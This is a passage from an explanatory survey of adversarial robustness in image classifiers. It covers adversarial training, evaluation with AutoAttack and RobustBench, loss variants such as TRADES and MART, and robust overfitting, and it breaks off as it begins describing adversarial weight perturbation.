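# Improving adversarial robustness through the training mechanism, the training data and the network architecture

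## What is the robustness gap, and what are the three ways to narrow it?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's colour values as input and outputs a label. Researchers usually grade it by its *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Even when clean accuracy is high, an attacker who knows the network can often find a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but produces a wrong label. An image changed in this way is called an *adversarial example*. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after an attack within a stated limit, and the *robustness gap* is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Researchers try to narrow the gap by changing the training mechanism, the training data or the network architecture.

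Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They computed a faint pattern and added it to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes, then labelled the animal a gibbon. The pattern changed the colour values by 0.007 on the network's own scale, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

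Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes to an input can fool a network because their effects add up. Suppose that part of a network multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights have an average magnitude of *m*. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε*mn*. This increase grows with the number of inputs even though each shift stays tiny, and a 32 by 32 pixel image with three colour channels already has 3,072 inputs. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common designs behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

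Any figure for robust accuracy depends on a *threat model*, the set of changes that an attacker may make. Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail images in ten classes, where the attacker may usually raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Papers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale colours to run from 0 to 1. The usual limit for the larger ImageNet pictures is 4/255. The attacker also knows the network's architecture and weights, which makes the attack *white-box*. Real attackers can do other things, such as rotating an image or pasting a patch onto it, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes robustness to these small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

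### One formula and three places to change it

*Adversarial training* means training on inputs that the trainer attacks afresh at each step, against the network as it currently stands. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an attack that takes a single step. The error rate on images from that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The modern form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who stated the goal as one optimisation problem. With the network written out as *f*, it reads:

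$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

In the formula, *x* is an image and *y* its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ from the permitted set 𝒮 (on CIFAR-10, every change of at most 8/255 per colour value). The network *f*, with weights θ, turns the altered image into a probability for each class. The loss *L* rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a permitted change can cause for this image. 𝔼 averages this maximum over images and labels from the distribution 𝒟, and the outer minimum means choosing the weights that make this average lowest.

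Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which repeats the following update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x}L(f_{\theta}(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after *t* steps is *xᵗ*, and the attack starts from a random point within the limit. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction in which the loss rises for each colour value. The function sgn keeps only that direction, plus or minus, and α is the length of the step. The projection Π then moves any value outside the limit back to its edge. Training on CIFAR-10 used 7 steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. Seven steps in one direction would add up to 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the limit.

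After the attack finishes, the trainer updates the weights on the altered images as in ordinary training. The attack starts over each time an image is reused, because the weights have changed. Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so a seven-step attack plus the weight update takes about eight times as much computation as a normal training step.

This procedure might not solve the problem in the formula. PGD could stop at a weak attack when a much stronger one exists elsewhere within the limit. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were very similar, with no outliers. This rules out a much worse image that gradients can easily find, but an isolated one could still exist. The weight update relies on Danskin's theorem, under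 which the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. A neural network under PGD meets neither condition, so the main evidence for the method is that the adversarial loss fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

The three families concern different symbols in the formula. Changes to the **training mechanism** concern the loss *L* and the two optimisations: how the trainer searches for δ, how it updates the weights, when it stops, and whether the final model uses a running average of earlier weights. Changes to the **data** concern 𝒟, the distribution of all possible images. The trainer has only a finite sample from 𝒟, and adding photographs or artificially generated pictures makes that sample represent 𝒟 better. Changes to the **architecture** concern *f*. A network can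 have more *capacity* (more or wider layers) or a different *design* (another arrangement of layers at the same size), and the two are easy to confuse.

Mądry and colleagues remark that, for a fixed set of permitted changes, the value of the problem depends entirely on the architecture, but this concerns the exact solution on the true distribution. The other two families still matter because actual training works from a finite sample and ends at an approximate minimum. Better data and better optimisation can each recover part of what is lost as a result.

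### How researchers measure robust accuracy

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper estimate, because a better attack might succeed on images where the one used failed. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is, a problem that affected much of the literature for several years. Computing the true robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, and methods that prove a lower bound often give a figure far below it.

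The most common cause was *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. Adversarial examples still exist, but PGD can no longer find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced gradient masking to three causes. A defence may include an operation that has no derivative, such as a filter on the input. It may add randomness, so that a single gradient is misleading. Or it may run the input through so many successive computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They developed an attack technique to overcome each one. For instance, if a filter returns roughly the image it received, the attacker applies it as usual in the forward pass and treats it as the identity function in the backward pass.

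They then examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, as robust to white-box attacks but without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, attacks without access to gradients beat attacks that have it, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger perturbation limit does not make attacks more successful, and an attack with no limit sometimes fails. Researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation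 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case of masking, which Athalye and colleagues had already acknowledged.

A fixed and reasonably strong test was the next step. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together *AutoAttack*, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every network:

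- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the limit and halves when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss so far has stalled. The search then resumes from the best image found.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with another loss and aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
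- **Square Attack** ignores gradients and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries to the network per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The new loss in APGD-DLR deals with a specific form of masking. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero. A designer can bring this about, even by accident, by multiplying all the class scores by a large constant, which leaves every label as it was. The *difference of logits ratio* removes the constant:

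$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{third}}}$$

*s* stands for a raw class score. The numerator is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, and the denominator is the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Any factor common to all the scores cancels. The targeted version changes the denominator slightly but keeps this property. In practice, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR can give very different results. A network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD-CE, which would have made it by far the most robust network of its day, but 41.16% under APGD-DLR.

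On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which does not mask its gradients, the four attacks separately reduced accuracy to 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%. Together they reduced it to 44.04%, because they succeed on partly different images. The previously reported figure was 47.04%. Across 49 networks without random components, Croce and Hein measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and for 13 of them it was more than ten points lower.

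AutoAttack is still not tailored to the defence it tests. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker studies how a particular defence works and designs the attack for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although nearly all the original papers had included some adaptive test. Existing techniques were enough, given a suitable loss and some care, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen, so they conclude that such tests cannot be automated. A robust accuracy from AutoAttack alone is therefore more trustworthy for a network that uses plain adversarial training than for one with an unusual component.

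*RobustBench*, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, is meant to combine the two kinds of test. It ranks networks by AutoAttack and lowers a network's score if any other attack has done better. It also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, which is a sign of masking. Entries need a public paper and, as a rule, a copy of the trained network. The leaderboard excludes networks that generally have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because no standard test is reliable for them. Its maintainers concede that these exclusions may bias the ranking. A separate column marks entries that used extra data.

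### The size of the gap on CIFAR-10

Most entries on the leaderboard are *WideResNets*. These are residual networks, which consist of blocks that each add their output to their input. A WideResNet-*d*-*k* has *d* layers and *k* times the basic number of channels (the parallel feature maps in a layer). For example, the network of Mądry and colleagues appears as WideResNet-34-10. Its three groups of blocks have 160, 320 and 640 channels, compared with 16, 32 and 64 in the basic version.

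The figures below come from RobustBench as it stood in April 2026, for the limit of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78 points |
| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10 points |
| Leading entry, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 points |

Ordinary training leaves no robustness at all. Adversarial training in its original form bought 44 points of it at a cost of several points of clean accuracy, and the leading entry has since added almost 30 more while recovering most of what clean accuracy had lost. Even so, an attacker can still make the best network fail on about one image in five that it would otherwise have labelled correctly. (One entry has a higher AutoAttack figure, 75.28%, but stands second because a further attack brought it down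 to 73.10%.)

Comparing the two adversarially trained networks is not enough to determine which family of methods made one more robust. The more robust network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. It also has nearly three times as many layers, each 1.6 times as wide, which gives it nearly eight times as many weights, because the number of weights in a convolution grows with the square of its width. Separating these effects requires experiments that change one factor at a time.

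### Other ways to divide the field

The division into mechanism, data and architecture is a convention, and other authors divide the methods differently. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into data enhancement, network design and training configurations. These categories sound similar, but the survey counts the attacks themselves as data enhancement, along with extra photographs and generated images. This has some logic, because the weight update receives only altered images. But it separates PGD, which falls under data, from the loss it serves, which falls under training configurations.

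A more useful test of whether a method belongs with the training data is whether someone could prepare its images without the network being trained. Generated images pass this test, as do images made by cutting and pasting between photographs. PGD's output depends on the network's current weights, so the attack belongs with the training mechanism.

No test assigns every method to just one of the three categories. Zhao and colleagues list the temperature of the softmax, a constant that sharpens or flattens the network's probabilities, under both network components and training configurations. They also classify separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images as network design, although these layers make sense only with a particular way of training. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) face the same difficulty with a different scheme in an earlier survey, *Advances in adversarial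 attacks and defenses in computer vision*. They treat adversarial training separately from changes to the model, but add that the boundary between the two is "often abstract" because adversarial training can be combined with almost any other defence.

Some methods fit none of the three families. For example, input purification cleans an image before the classifier receives it, detection only flags suspicious images, and mixtures combine a standard classifier with a robust one.

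## How do changes to the adversarial objective improve robustness?

The *objective* is the quantity that training minimizes. In plain adversarial training, it is the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and the clean image never enters the loss. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 after an attack. The loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, whether the network gave that class 0.9 or 0.6 on the clean image. Plain adversarial training therefore does not distinguish an unstable network, whose probability fell under attack, from one that was already unsure.

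### TRADES: one term for accuracy and one for stability

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a loss that tells these cases apart. They begin with *robust error*, the share of images that the network gets wrong under the worst permitted change, and split it in two:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

*Natural error* is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. *Boundary error* is the share that it classifies correctly but that a permitted change can push across the nearby decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. No image counts towards both, so the two add up exactly to robust error. Robust error minus natural error equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so boundary error is the same as the robustness gap.

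Neither error can serve directly as a training loss. Each one counts images, and a small change in the weights usually leaves a count as it was, so the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a smooth stand-in φ, called a *surrogate loss*. They work with two classes, where the network outputs a single score *f(x)* that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The product *f(x)f(x′)* is then negative exactly when the attacked image *x′* gets a different label from the clean image *x*. Their main theorem is:

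$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^{*}_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(R_{\phi}(f)-R^{*}_{\phi}\big)+\mathbb{E}\,\max_{x'}\ \phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)$$

The left side is the amount by which the network's robust error exceeds the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. The first term on the right measures how far the network's average surrogate loss on clean images, *R*<sub>φ</sub>, is above its minimum, and the function ψ⁻¹ converts that excess into an error rate. The last term measures how much an attack can change the predictions, and λ is any positive constant. If both terms are small, robust error is close to the best possible natural error.

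The bound holds for every data distribution if φ meets some mild conditions. A companion theorem shows that nobody can tighten it for all distributions at once, because in some cases the two sides are almost equal. Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on handwritten ones and threes and found that the two sides differed by less than 0.007. The bound does not guarantee that training will make the right-hand side small. It also assumes the true distribution, two classes and an exact worst-case attack, whereas training on CIFAR-10 uses a finite sample, ten classes and PGD.

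For more than two classes they extend the idea by a heuristic step and call the result TRADES. With *p(x)* as the network's list of class probabilities, the usual form of the loss is:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=-\log p_{y}(x)+\beta\,\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{k}p_{k}\log\frac{p_{k}}{q_{k}}$$

The first term of the loss is cross-entropy on the clean image. The second contains the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the clean and attacked predictions match and grows as they differ more. The constant β, which equals 1/λ, sets how heavily the loss penalizes this difference.

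Take the unstable network again, with a clean prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and an attacked prediction of (0.6, 0.4). The cross-entropy is −log 0.9 = 0.105. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. With β = 5, the loss is 0.105 + 5 × 0.226 = 1.24. The unsure network has no divergence to pay for, so its loss stays at 0.51. With β = 1 the preference reverses, because the unstable network's loss is then only 0.33. The two networks tie at a β of about 1.8. (The order of the predictions inside the divergence matters. Zhao and colleagues write them the other way round in their survey, which would give 0.311 instead of 0.226.)

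The attack used in training also changes, with PGD now searching for the image that raises the divergence most. The search starts from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image itself and has zero gradient there. The divergence doesn't depend on a label, so a trainer can also compute the second term on unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a small residual network, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

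| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78 points |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33 points |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00 points |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08 points |

As β rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while increasing it from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

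RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 53.08% under AutoAttack for TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10, with β = 6 and no extra data. That is nine points above the original network of Mądry and colleagues, but much of the difference has causes other than the loss. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGAT*, trained both methods on this architecture and measured 51.69% for plain adversarial training and 53.40% for TRADES. For a smaller network, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, report 48.21% for plain adversarial training and 49.03% for TRADES at the best point of each training run. By the end of training, these had fallen to 42.46% and 46.80%. The TRADES loss therefore adds one or two points over a well-run baseline, and when training stops can matter more.

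Baselines need checking even within one paper. Gowda and colleagues report 44.04% for plain adversarial training on a WideResNet-34-10 in one table and 53.42% in another. The higher figure would put plain adversarial training ahead of TRADES, but it is identical to the RobustBench result for a network twice as wide, a WideResNet-34-20, and may belong to that network.

### Giving some images more weight

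TRADES applies the same β to every image. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) questioned this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They trained a small network adversarially until it labelled 87% of the clean training images correctly. They then picked out the 13% it got wrong and an equally large group it got right, and trained the network again. Robustness on test images fell sharply when they left the wrongly labelled group unattacked, but changed little when they left the other group unattacked.

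A weaker attack on the wrongly labelled images barely changed the outcome, but adding a KL term to their loss improved it clearly. Wang and colleagues concluded that these images call for a different loss more than a different attack. Their method, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), uses:

$$L_{\text{MART}}=-\log p_{y}(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_{k}(x')\Big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_{y}(x)\big)$$

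The first two terms, ordinary cross-entropy and a penalty on the most probable wrong class, are both computed on the attacked image. The last factor, 1 − *p<sub>y</sub>(x)*, is large when the network gives the clean image's correct label a low probability. It multiplies the divergence by 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and by 0.7 when it is 0.3. This continuous weight replaces a hard split between correctly and incorrectly classified images, which gradient descent could not optimise.

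On a WideResNet-34-10, Wang and colleagues reported 58.56% robust accuracy for MART under 20-step PGD, compared with 56.40% for TRADES. They also checked for several of the usual signs of gradient masking and found none. But under AutoAttack, Liu and colleagues measured 51.10% for MART, below TRADES and slightly below plain adversarial training.

Results with extra data show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues used MART to train a WideResNet-28-10 with 500,000 additional unlabelled images and compared it with robust self-training, which applies the TRADES loss to the same kind of data. Under PGD, MART reached 65.04% robust accuracy and robust self-training 63.10%. But under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists MART at 56.29% and robust self-training at 59.53% on the same architecture, both with extra data.

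GAIRAT, the method of *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), gives more weight to training images closer to the decision boundary. Networks that easily fit every clean training image still fail on many attacked ones after 100 epochs (passes through the training set), because they need enough capacity to classify a whole neighbourhood around each image correctly. The paper argues that if capacity is scarce, training should use more of it on images near the boundary, which are easiest to attack.

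Nobody can measure that distance exactly in a large network, so GAIRAT counts the PGD steps, κ, that it takes to fool the current network, out of a maximum of *K*. The weight on the image's loss is:

$$\omega=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

Here λ controls how strongly the weights differ and is unrelated to the λ in TRADES. With λ = 0 and *K* = 10, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1. An image that it first misclassifies after five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that it still classifies correctly after all ten has a weight of about 0.00005. The trainer rescales the weights within each batch and may weight all images equally early in training, when the distances are not very informative.

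Liu and colleagues tested these objectives on the same architecture, a WideResNet-34-10, using the training settings of the original papers:

| Method | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 55.08% | 51.69% | 3.39 points |
| TRADES | 56.10% | 53.40% | 2.70 points |
| MART | 58.56% | 51.10% | 7.46 points |
| GAIRAT | 59.54% | 40.30% | 19.24 points |

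GAIRAT is the best of the four under PGD and by far the worst under AutoAttack. Its weights may explain this, though this experiment does not test it. Once PGD fails on an image, that image gets almost no weight in the loss, so training does little to push the decision boundary further from it. The network may therefore learn to resist PGD, which sets the weights, but remain vulnerable to other attacks.

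RobustBench lists a GAIRAT network at 59.64% robust accuracy, but this is a WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra data and tested at a slightly smaller attack limit of 7.9/255. Robust self-training reaches 59.53% with the same architecture and its own extra data, so there is no sign on the leaderboard that GAIRAT's reweighting adds much.

### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

A higher β lowers clean accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a loss can be unavoidable for a robust classifier. In their constructed example, one input feature usually agrees with the label and is hard to alter, while many others are each weakly correlated with the label. A classifier that combines the weak features is almost always right, but an attacker can reverse its prediction by shifting each of them slightly. A robust classifier has to ignore these features and lose the accuracy they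 provide.

Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates every ε, which is also the furthest an attacker can move a point. A classifier that knows the pattern has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 1, because the attacker can move any point to one of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of one half, and its robust error is the same because no attack can change its answer. This robustness is of little use, since the classifier ignores its input.

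Both examples depend on classes that overlap or lie within perturbation distance of each other. Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that the classes in benchmark image datasets are separated, so the alternating line is a poor model of them. Raghunathan and colleagues showed, also in 2020, that infinite data could remove the trade-off. These results suggest that the conflict on ordinary image benchmarks comes from limited data and imperfect training, but they do not show that training on 50,000 images can avoid it.

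Attempts to avoid the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness by changing the training procedure have had mixed results. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* conjectures that the trade-off is not inevitable, based partly on *friendly adversarial training*, which stops each attack soon after it has fooled the network, so the network trains on milder examples. On a WideResNet-34-10, Gowda and colleagues list friendly training at 86.60% clean accuracy and 47.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, and TRADES at 84.73% and 52.95%. Friendly training is therefore about two points more accurate than TRADES on clean data but more than five points less accurate under attack.

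Their own method, CURE, starts with a network trained on clean images. It then updates only the weights with the largest gradients on clean and attacked images, and keeps the predictions close to those of a slowly changing copy of the network. The loss is otherwise similar to that of TRADES. On the WideResNet, CURE reached 87.05% clean and 52.10% robust accuracy, again gaining on one measure and losing on the other. On a ResNet-18, it beat TRADES on both, with 86.76% against 82.41% clean accuracy and 49.69% against 48.37% robust accuracy. The same network could therefore do better with the same images than it had under TRADES.

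### Two revisions of the loss: SCORE and decoupled KL

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022, addresses the conflict by redefining robust error. The usual definition requires every point within the limit to keep the original image's label, even where the true label changes. The paper's *self-consistent robust error* (SCORE) instead compares the prediction at the altered point with the true label probabilities at that same point. Under this definition, the classifier that matches the pattern has no error on the alternating line.

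Nobody knows the true probabilities at altered points, so the trainer still relies on the original label. The practical change is to measure disagreement with a distance, such as squared error, instead of the KL divergence.

The *decoupled KL loss* (NeurIPS 2024) splits the KL divergence into two simpler losses that can be altered separately: a weighted squared error on the differences between class scores, and a cross-entropy that uses one prediction as the target for the other. Their sum has the same gradients as the original divergence. In the improved version, the squared-error part can adjust the scores of both the clean and the attacked image. Its weights come from class averages, so a single unusual image has less influence.

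Without extra data, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with the decoupled KL loss reaches 57.09% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench, four points above TRADES. The same architecture trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a technique for reducing overfitting, reaches 56.17%, so newer objectives should be compared with that baseline as well as with TRADES.

Both SCORE networks and the other decoupled KL results below used generated images, which the leaderboard mentions in a note but does not mark in its extra-data column. The fairest comparison is with entries that have the same architecture and number of generated images. These are *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* for SCORE and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* for decoupled KL, though other training settings may still differ. The figures for CIFAR-100, a version of the task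 with a hundred classes, come from a separate RobustBench ranking.

| Objective and dataset | Network | Generated images | Clean / robust | Comparison entry, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 88.61% / 61.04% | 87.33% / 60.73% |
| SCORE, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 89.01% / 63.35% | 88.54% / 64.20% |
| SCORE, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.66% / 31.08% | 62.41% / 32.06% |
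| SCORE, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 65.56% / 33.05% | 63.56% / 34.64% |
| Decoupled KL, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16% / 67.73% | 92.44% / 67.31% |
| Decoupled KL, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 73.85% / 39.18% | 72.58% / 38.77% |

SCORE has higher clean accuracy in all four comparisons but lower robust accuracy in three, so it mostly trades robustness for clean accuracy rather than improving both. Decoupled KL has higher robust accuracy in both of its comparisons, by about 0.4 points, and on CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy is also more than a point higher.

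### Training with a guide network

Another group of objectives replaces the fixed label with the output of a second network. In *learnable boundary guided adversarial training*, or LBGAT (2021), a guide network learns from clean images while a target network learns from attacked ones. Training pushes the target's raw class scores on an attacked image towards the guide's scores on the clean version. Because both networks train at the same time, the guide's scores also move towards the target's. After training, only the target is used to classify images.

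Liu and colleagues noticed that the target became more robust when the guide's clean accuracy was somewhat lower. They suspected that a guide which learns too fast sets scores that the target cannot match under attack. Their method, AdaGAT, therefore adds a term that pulls the guide further towards the target:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(g(x),y\big)+\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x'),g(x)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\overline{f(x')},g(x)\big)$$

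CE is cross-entropy and MSE is mean squared error. The bar marks the target's output as a constant during training, so the last term changes only the guide. A second version takes the square root of that term, which makes it more sensitive to small differences. If λ is too large, the guide matches the target and can no longer improve it. With the plain squared error, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.50% at λ = 1, peaked at 53.71% at λ = 2 and fell to 53.49% at λ = 3.

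The square-root version reached 53.87% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10 target and a ResNet-18 guide. Liu and colleagues present this as a gain over LBGAT, which scored 52.23% in their tests. In the same table, it beat TRADES by less than half a point, though it requires training a second network. The comparison also omits the target's clean accuracy, so readers can't tell whether improving robustness reduced it.

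The choice of baseline matters more on CIFAR-100. AdaGAT reached 27.79% robust accuracy there, compared with 27.16% for LBGAT. RobustBench lists another LBGAT network with the same architecture at 29.33%, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower than that of the 27.16% network. LBGAT reaches 31.20% when combined with weight perturbation, and the decoupled KL loss reaches 31.91% on the same architecture without extra data.

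## Why do robust networks overfit, and which training procedures prevent it?

In ordinary training, extra epochs rarely do much harm. Test accuracy usually levels off or keeps improving even after the network fits all its training images. Adversarial training is different. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout its 200 epochs. They reduced the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end. Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this *robust overfitting*, and they found it on all four datasets they tried:

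| Dataset | Limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is *early stopping*, keeping the weights from when robust accuracy was near its peak. With the best saved weights, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used for TRADES. They had reported 56.6% for TRADES, which also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the gains then claimed for newer methods.

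This comparison used the test images to choose when to stop training, which normally makes a result look too good, but the effect was small. When Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point for a ResNet-18 using 1,000 images held out from the training set, the network reached 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at the best point on the test set. A larger weakness is that they used PGD instead of AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, TRADES keeps a lead of one or two points over a well-run baseline.

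Other standard remedies did no better than early stopping. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the robust accuracy curve but also lowered its peak. Penalising large weights, masking out part of each image (*cutout*) and blending pairs of images (*mixup*) all left final robust accuracy below 53.1%. Wider networks had higher peak and final robust accuracy, but still lost robustness after the peak. Only additional unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping, reaching at best 59.8% robust accuracy.

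### Why robustness on test images falls

Adversarial training can make a network much more robust on its training images than on new ones. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs resisted PGD on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is less than ten points.

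Researchers have proposed several causes of robust overfitting, which may overlap. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to label noise, meaning labels that do not properly fit the attacked images. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that networks memorise specific training patterns too strongly, and that ordinary overfitting has the same cause. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to the min-max formula, in which the attacker and the trainer optimise the same loss. In the paper's alternative, the attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, which reportedly eliminates robust overfitting.

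To see which layers are involved in overfitting, Gowda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean images, then retrained only some of its four blocks adversarially. Retraining only the early blocks reduced overfitting but lowered accuracy. Retraining the two middle blocks kept robust accuracy fairly stable without as large a loss.

The explanation with the most direct experimental support concerns the *weight loss landscape*, which is how the adversarial loss changes with small changes to the weights. "Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization" plotted this landscape by moving a trained network's weights in a random direction and attacking the images afresh at each point. Before robust accuracy peaked, the loss hardly changed with the weights, so the landscape was flat. After the peak, the landscape became steadily sharper as the gap between training and test robustness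 grew. TRADES, MART and early stopping all gave flatter landscapes than plain adversarial training run to the end.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

This correlation does not prove that a sharp landscape causes overfitting. *Adversarial weight perturbation*, or AWP, tests the idea by flattening the landscape deliberately. It adds a second attack, on the weights, to the formula for adversarial training:

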